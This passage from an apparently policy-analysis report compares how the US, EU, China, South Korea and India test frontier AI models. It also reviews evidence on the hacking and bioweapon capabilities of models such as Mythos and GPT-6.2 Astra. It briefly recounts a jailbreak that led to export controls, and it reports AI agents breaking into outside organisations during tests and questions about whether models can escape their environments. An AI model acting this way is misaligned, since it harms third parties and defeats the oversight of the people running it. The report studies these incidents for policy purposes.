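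Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the model's safeguards. As far as it could tell, the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws found were minor and already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

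The warning seems to have come from Amazon. Administration officials said Lutnick acted after Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation. He said that evaluation was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. The public has not seen the government's evaluation. If CAISI examined the safeguards before the launch and then judged the model too risky three days later, it either learned something new or missed something the first time.

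Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the department to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. However, the department regularly uses the same instrument, an "is-informed" letter, to tell chip companies privately that they need a licence to supply particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. Other lawyers questioned whether the law applied at all, because people use these models over the internet without receiving a copy, and export rules generally do not control remote access. Representative Sam Liccardo described the step as "a significant new application of export control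 authorities" in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question open.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lutnick later withdrew the export controls entirely, citing a new evaluation of the risk of the models reaching the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

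By then officials had intervened with a second company, OpenAI. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked it to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. On 26 June OpenAI released the top version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners (The Next Web, 2026). The company proposed names and officials responded to them. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the White House cleared a general release for 9 July after technical tests and further talks.

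In this case officials cited no law. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school saw "a backdoor licensing regime" taking shape (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Kessler's testimony supports him. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

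Hostility toward Anthropic over its quarrel with the military does not explain why officials restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had been cooperating with officials for some time when they restricted it, two weeks after Anthropic. A source told Axios that they did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability. It is still reasonable to suspect that Lutnick was punishing Anthropic, since he acted on a weak-looking jailbreak and at first left rival models alone. Hostility may have made Anthropic's treatment harsher, as it received a legal order while OpenAI received a request.

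### From hacking tests to a wider accord

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, as Stanciuc reported. Officials kept the text private, which led to complaints that large companies would benefit. By September, when officials reportedly asked that British testers wait, they evidently expected to test every frontier model.

Trump's public position changed less than his officials' conduct. After signing the White House accord with six AI companies on 29 September, he called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, as Mascellino reported. The two-page text asks each developer for four layers of protection:

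- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. It also calls on companies to ensure their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models being tested had reached outside systems. The accord gives government testers no role in these measures and says only that it may "eventually make sense" to put them into law.

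On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That is a much wider group than the bankers and security officials of the spring. The force's members adopted a charter on 15 October that gave them 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that they had commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

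Clayton and Cairncross took charge of following up the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was to build a system for developers to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Even so, by early December the task force had told developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Developers had pledged in September to have such auditors, but the director of national intelligence had now given them a deadline. As with GPT-5.6, officials asked for compliance without citing a law.

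Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but only if the government and others take part. The administration was attempting roughly this, although it had not decided what its own role would be.

### Which motive fits?

Fear of hacking best explains the return to testing in the spring. For 15 months the administration had shown little interest in the dangers of frontier models. It changed course within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and officials repeatedly named Mythos as the reason. Hassett cited it when he proposed an approval process, and the source who explained the restrictions on GPT-5.6 compared that model with Mythos. Public opinion moves too slowly to explain such an abrupt change. Bannon's letter, the clearest show of political pressure, came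 just before Trump cancelled the draft.

The design of the June order fits the same explanation. Biden had also asked about biological weapons, but Trump's officials set a threshold only for hacking, let the NSA choose that threshold and put the Treasury in charge of coordinating repairs. These choices make sense if the officials were worried about banks. But the narrow focus is weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI's separate agreements with developers already covered a broader range of national security risks, and because the NSA's expertise is in hacking.

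The administration's wish to stay ahead of China explains the mild policy, the cancelled ceremony, the cut from 90 days to 30 and the clause about licences. The CSIS analysts think the shorter period was probably a compromise between the two camps, which seems right. Trump appears to have cared more about the race with China than about the danger, and accepted testing once his advisers had made it short and optional.

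Görgen offers a less flattering explanation, that the intelligence agencies wanted to be the first to use a powerful tool. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for them not to have early access. An order that lets the NSA examine a hacking model before almost anyone else would serve that purpose well. But the agencies could have had early access without delaying any release. In June officials went further and kept both companies' models from the public, even though this also took them away from American defenders. Concern about misuse explains that decision better than a wish to acquire the models does, though officials could easily have had both motives.

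Concern about hacking explains less of what happened in the autumn. The accord and the task force also covered biology and the control of models, and the incidents at three of the signatories help explain this wider range of subjects. They relied on company promises and private auditors, which suggests that Trump wanted to answer public concern without accepting regulation. That fits his remark that companies should police themselves. The task force gave the study of AI's risks to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. David Sacks was one of the council's co-chairs when the May draft collapsed.

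## Why do the European Union, China, South Korea and India test for different things?

American officials built their 2026 tests around hacking, but other governments look for different dangers. The European Union wants developers to check for risks to public safety and citizens' rights. China tests what chatbots will write, starting with political content. South Korea leaves developers to identify most of the risks themselves. India briefly required government permission for unreliable models but didn't describe any test. These governments had different worries and worked with the laws and officials they already had.

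### A European product law stretched to cover frontier models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The proposal borrowed the approach of EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices, whose makers must show they are safe before selling them. Its strictest rules applied to particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or running a power grid. The final law aims to promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, according to Practice Source's *The AI Act has been published in the EU Official Journal* (2024). Elsewhere, regulators had mostly settled for ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

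This approach doesn't suit general-purpose models well, because a developer cannot list everything people will do with one. During the negotiations, lawmakers therefore added separate duties for developers of such models, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that come specifically from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. These risks must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

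The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Unlike Biden's threshold, this one was low enough to cover GPT-4. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the Commission can change the criteria as technology develops, and a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

Under Article 55, the text of which appears in activemind.legal's *Article 55*, developers of these models must:

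- evaluate the model with up-to-date, standardised methods, including adversarial testing (another name for red-teaming), and document the work
- assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from developing, releasing or using the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

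Under the article, developers choose the tests, and there is no pass mark. Lawmakers added in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, that developers should evaluate a model, particularly before its first release, and that outsiders may do some of the testing.

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers may sign it or find another way to meet their duties. The safety chapter requires signatories always to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They decide in advance how much risk they would accept, test the model against that limit, and report to the AI Office by the time they release it. They must also bring in independent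 evaluators, with some exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), that commits them to reassess a model after a serious incident and add safeguards if the risk is no longer acceptable.

Fundamental rights inspired much of the original law, but they have a smaller place in these tests. Developers must consider them when looking for further risks, yet the Code leaves them off its list of four risks. In public, the Commission still lists threats to fundamental rights alongside cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of human control, as it did in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Fundamental rights probably play a smaller part in testing for the same practical reason as in Biden's order, which is that a test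 before release reveals little about unfair treatment.

Lawmakers had little evidence of their own about frontier models. The Commission's impact assessment dated from 2021 and mainly concerned particular uses of AI. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, which explains the new duties, mentions weapons, loss of control and discriminatory content, and says that "international approaches" had identified the need to watch for misuse and loss of control. The European Union was relying partly on the judgment of other governments, whose own evidence was thin. Article 55 is at least better than Biden's reporting rule at producing evidence, because it requires companies to run tests.

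### Whether Brussels can reach a model before release

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

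On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, had found the office "very cooperative" until then. He wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

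OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. Both had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which drew on Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape. By late November the Commission had also asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected Europe, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

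These cases exposed a weakness in using product law. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this means the Commission has no power over the incidents. The Commission told Soares that the duties for a model last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts disagree on how the office's powers apply to unreleased models.

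Article 55 supports the Commission's reading because it explicitly covers risks from a model's development. The exemption also does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", although a developer whose agent escapes from a simulated network did not intend to test it in the real world. Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest penalties suit products on sale. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the market achieves little if only the company's own staff are using it. Fines would be more useful.

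Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks money, experts and political backing. In an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked for the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Thirty-six people could check a few models thoroughly, but they would struggle to repeat every developer's tests.

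Amendments to the Act have postponed the rules for many high-risk uses until December 2027 or later. For now, the Act applies more strongly to general-purpose models than to the particular products it was mainly designed to regulate.

### How China examines a chatbot

China's rules focus on a service's influence on the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities" have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this covers public chatbots and similar products. The rule has no compute threshold, so it applies to a small model behind a popular chatbot but not to a far more powerful one that a company uses only in its laboratory.

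The company normally runs the first tests itself or hires an evaluator. It submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials also tested models with their own questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. A service cannot properly launch until it completes the filing, so the system works much like a licence.

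Officials first drafted detailed requirements in 2023 to put the measures into practice, as Conventus Law explained in *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. These requirements became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, but companies have good reason to follow it because its drafters wrote it to support filing. The drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

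The standard lists 31 risks. Companies must write a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum number for each risk, to test whether a model produces content that poses these risks.

| Type of content | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discriminatory | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright | 5 | 20 | 100 |
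| Violates other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so companies decide how to distribute the other 870 questions. They must also write two banks of at least 500 questions each, one for questions the model should refuse and one for questions it should answer. The assessment then has three parts:

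1. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the main bank and have people check the answers, then test at least 1,000 with software. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
2. Testers ask at least 300 of the questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95%.
3. Testers ask at least 300 of the questions that it should answer. It may refuse no more than 5%.

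Companies must update the banks every month. They must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and filter the data they train on. They may not use a source if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy" information.

### How much of the Chinese test is political?

The first three risks on the list are openly political: inciting people to subvert state power, damaging national security or the national image, and encouraging separatism or undermining unity. The other five in the same group include terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information.

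If a company includes only the minimum number of questions on each risk, the three political risks account for 150 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank, or 7.5%. A model that answered all of these unacceptably and everything else perfectly would score about 92.5%, enough to pass. But in the refusal test, the same three risks supply at least 60 of the 500 questions, or 12%, so a model that answered them all could refuse at most 88% and would fail. Actual question banks may contain far more political questions, particularly if companies expect officials to ask about politics.

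The third part of the assessment rules out chatbots that pass the refusal test by declining every question about politics. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model has to answer nearly all of them. The government therefore wants chatbots that discuss China's political system in acceptable terms, which requires more of developers than making chatbots refuse.

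CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* includes an editors' note describing the draft as mainly aimed at preventing content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, bullying, defamation, copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's hold on power. Many democracies also restrict some of this content. Political control is the clearest motive for the Chinese test, but the standard also includes some ordinary consumer protection, such as checks on whether a medical chatbot gives sound information.

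The drafters give a vaguer official reason in their introduction, citing "a large number of new cybersecurity risks and challenges" without figures or examples of harm. Despite that wording, the assessment does not measure whether a model can break into a computer. It covers some dangerous requests, since bomb instructions could count as promoting terrorism or violence, but it judges the text a model produces, not what an agent could do with tools. CSET also doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies update their models so quickly in a fiercely competitive market.

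Other official Chinese documents do discuss catastrophes. The standard is based on a technical document of February 2024 that told companies to pay attention to long-term risks. It mentioned models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 a national standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Both documents offer general guidance on these dangers, without test questions or pass marks. None of the dangers is named among the standard's 31 risks, so a company can complete the assessment without testing for them.

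### South Korea's light duty on the largest models

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 with support from the ruling party and the opposition, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI, trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). That threshold is ten times the European one and the same as Biden's.

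Under Article 32 the developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, which means starting before launch. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The article doesn't specify particular dangers or any test that the developer must run or pass, and leaves the ministry to add detail through decrees and guidelines.

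South Korea has separate rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, energy and student assessment, where the concern is the effect on people's lives and rights. These rules apply to systems of any size, and a system can fall under both sets of rules, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. South Korea separated two concerns that the EU combined in its definition of systemic risk.

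*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the frontier duties a world first. South Korea may have been the first country to adopt such duties nationwide, but the EU's duties had already applied for more than five months.

South Korea's government said it wanted its AI Act to strengthen the country's AI industry, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The Act's purpose clause adds human rights, dignity and quality of life, as quoted in CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026). None of these aims rests on a particular test result or incident involving a frontier model. On the government's account, safety rules help an industry grow because people are more willing to use products they trust.

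The details fit that reasoning. The government promised "minimum regulation" (Jeon, 2025, *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act*) and kept the penalties low. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry will not impose fines until January 2027 (AlgeriaTech, *What the Law Actually Says*). Leading developers would hardly notice such a sum. The ministry's powers to inspect companies, order corrections and suspend services it considers dangerous, which it already has, would matter much more to them.

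Promoting industry was not the only motive, though, since the ministry refused when companies asked it to suspend the duties altogether. It offered flexible enforcement and a delay in fines instead, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

### India's two weeks of licensing

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. Gemini replied that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to datenschutz notizen's *A Tale of Two Advisories*. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy minister for information technology, accused Google of breaking Indian law and said unreliability was no excuse.

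On 1 March, with voting in the general election due to begin on 19 April, the ministry issued an advisory to internet platforms. Anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users would need the "explicit permission of the Government of India", as quoted by Asia Financial. The ministry also told platforms to prevent bias, discrimination and threats to elections, and to label synthetic media, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*.

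The quarrel over Gemini was the immediate trigger for the advisory, but the ministry was already worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. It had issued an advisory on them in December 2023, and the new one built on it, according to JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models*. The worry about deepfakes explains the labelling rule much better than it explains the demand for permission, since a well-tested image generator can produce them as easily as an unreliable one.

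The advisory set no tests or pass mark by which a developer could show that a model was reliable, and it left terms such as "untested" and "Indian Internet" undefined. The minister objected to the content of Gemini's answer about Modi, but even a good benchmark might not have led to a different answer, because Gemini had attributed the accusation to others and some experts had made it.

The demand alarmed India's technology industry. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Chandrasekhar said on 4 March that only large platforms, not start-ups, would need permission. Lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the legal power to license AI models through an advisory about the duties of internet platforms.

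On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping its demands that companies seek permission and submit status reports. Companies could now offer unreliable models if they labelled them properly, but they still had to prevent unlawful content, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, interpreted the episode as a sign of the government's agility. The ministry did correct its mistake quickly, but it could have avoided it by asking developers beforehand what "unreliable" would mean. The speed of the retreat suggests that the ministry issued the demand in response to a political embarrassment, without a worked-out plan for testing.

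### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and wants to offer it as a public chatbot. The model is very good at hacking and readily criticises any country's leaders.

| Where | What the developer would have to do | What could block the launch |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test for hacking and other systemic risks, and document the work | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict the model |
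| China | Pass the content tests and complete the filing | Failing to refuse political questions; hacking ability goes unmeasured |
| South Korea | Nothing under Article 32, because the model is below the threshold | Nothing under Article 32 |
| India, 1–15 March 2024 | Ask permission if the model counted as untested or unreliable | An official's refusal, with no published standard to meet |

The same model would therefore worry European officials because of what it can do and Chinese officials because of what it writes. If the developer made it refuse political questions but didn't reduce its hacking ability, it would be more likely to pass in China, but European officials' main concern would remain.

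Motives explain part of this difference, and existing law explains much of the rest. China had required security assessments of influential internet services since 2018, so when chatbots arrived, its internet regulator already had a procedure focused on public opinion. The European Union had decades of experience with product safety. India's ministry relied on its rules for internet platforms, and South Korea gave the job to a ministry that also promotes the technology industry.

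The rules a government adds reveal more about its priorities than the rules it inherited. European lawmakers added duties for frontier models that were not in product law, which suggests that they took the dangers of these models seriously even with little evidence. Chinese officials have described similar dangers in their guidance since 2024 but left them out of the 2025 standard. They may have judged catastrophic risks less urgent than political ones. They may also have found them harder to test, because a company can write 2,000 questions about forbidden content far more cheaply than it can run an uplift trial on biological weapons.

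## How strong is the evidence on hacking and biological weapons?

Governments cite hacking and biological weapons more often than other dangers when they ask for tests. Hacking is much easier to study, because a model can attack a practice computer system and either get in or fail. Nobody can safely ask a model to help make a real biological weapon, so researchers use exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work instead. The evidence on hacking is therefore stronger, although most of it comes from tests on systems that nobody was defending.

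### What Anthropic measured in Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, nearly all the public evidence came from the company. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported on two separate skills, both of which an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw in software. The second is writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent, such as running the attacker's code.

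To test exploit writing, the team reused flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mozilla had already fixed them in a newer version. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from two new benchmarks led by university researchers. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in the JavaScript engine behind Chrome, and ExploitGym uses 898 in a wider range of software. In each case the model receives a known flaw and has to exploit it.

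| Test | Who ran it | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Anthropic | 181 working exploits | 2, in several hundred attempts | Covers only one part of the browser |
| ExploitBench | Anthropic; the benchmark's creators checked the results | Ran its own code in 21 of 41 cases | None | The model also receives the repair, which helps to explain the flaw |
| ExploitGym | Anthropic | 157 of 898 | 15 of 898 | Some standard defences switched off |

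Anthropic ran all three tests on its own model, but the gap is too large and consistent to dismiss as marketing. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the British and American government institutes used ExploitBench on a Chinese model in July, so they evidently thought it was useful.

Anthropic's figures on software flaws are harder to check. Carlini and colleagues said Mythos had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, so the team could describe very few. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the findings it withheld, which will let outsiders confirm later that Anthropic had them in April.

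Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The team estimated that Mythos would have found more than a thousand critical flaws if this rate held for the rest. That extrapolation is shaky because Anthropic sent its reviewers the flaws that looked most severe, which may not resemble the others.

In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the claims "overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model or tell what role humans had played. Carlini and colleagues say that almost all the flaws came from runs in which nobody intervened after the first instruction. The complaint about outside evaluation was reasonable when Anthropic made its announcement, but Britain's AISI soon published its own tests.

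### What AISI found

AISI began with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model had completed any challenge at that level.

The institute then tried a longer exercise called The Last Ones, in which an attacker takes over a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement was more modest in average steps completed, which rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate, since 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

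In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend. The institute could not say how far ahead, because only six of its tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time.

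Both networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's. The model started with access to the network, no security staff were watching, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once it had access to their networks, and that nobody could yet say how it would do against well-defended ones.

### A real jump in one skill

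Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

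According to the review, some people saw no jump because several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued that the latest models' gains fitted long-term trends, but it supported this with a forecast about a software engineering benchmark. A model could easily stay on trend in ordinary programming while far exceeding the trend in developing exploits.

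The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations published, and in May 2026 the number was 262% above its 2025 level. The rise could reflect Mythos's abilities, but it could also reflect more searching, because Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. More searching finds more flaws, even with an older model. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them of high severity.

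The best counterexample is curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

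When Bessent and Powell met the banks in April, they had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own results. Trump signed the June order nine days before Epoch AI published its review. The later evidence largely supports officials' concern about exploits, but it gives less support to the idea that Mythos could find flaws that nobody else could.

### Repairs and actual attacks

The same skills help defenders. Mozilla's engineers fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release after an early version of Mythos had examined the browser, according to a company statement that Schneier (2026) quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. The gap between this figure and the 22 flaws that Opus 4.6 found reflects effort as well as ability, because Mozilla's team had been working on the problem "around the clock" since February. The reports also improved. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening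 Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only months earlier, AI-written bug reports had been known mostly as "unwanted slop" that volunteers had to spend time disproving.

In a similar exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models over two weeks to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real ones.

There is less evidence of real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The model did most of the work, but people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. According to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by scientists from many countries, treats such semi-autonomous attacks by states as having happened,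 whereas the previous edition discussed them largely as hypothetical.

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public and no catastrophe had followed. This is fair evidence about GPT-5.5 but weak evidence about the finished version of Mythos, which was considerably better at writing exploits. GPT-5.5 was also released with OpenAI's safeguards, so its record is little evidence of what a model can do without them.

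By December the hardest tests had moved well beyond Mythos. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Though the sample is small, it implies a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions.

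The test conditions still helped the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is good evidence of what someone might do with a stolen or unrestricted copy, but much weaker evidence of what a customer could do with the public version.

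### Early studies of biological weapons

Two studies from January 2024 compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked teams of three to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were. With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been statistically significant, and the participants used public models that often refused to help.

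OpenAI ran a larger study with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the biologists among them had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Both studies graded written answers and did not test laboratory work. They appeared the month Biden's reporting duty took effect. That duty was meant to detect dangers in later, stronger models, so the lack of clear uplift from existing models was not a strong reason to abandon it.

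### The virology exam and Anthropic's safeguards

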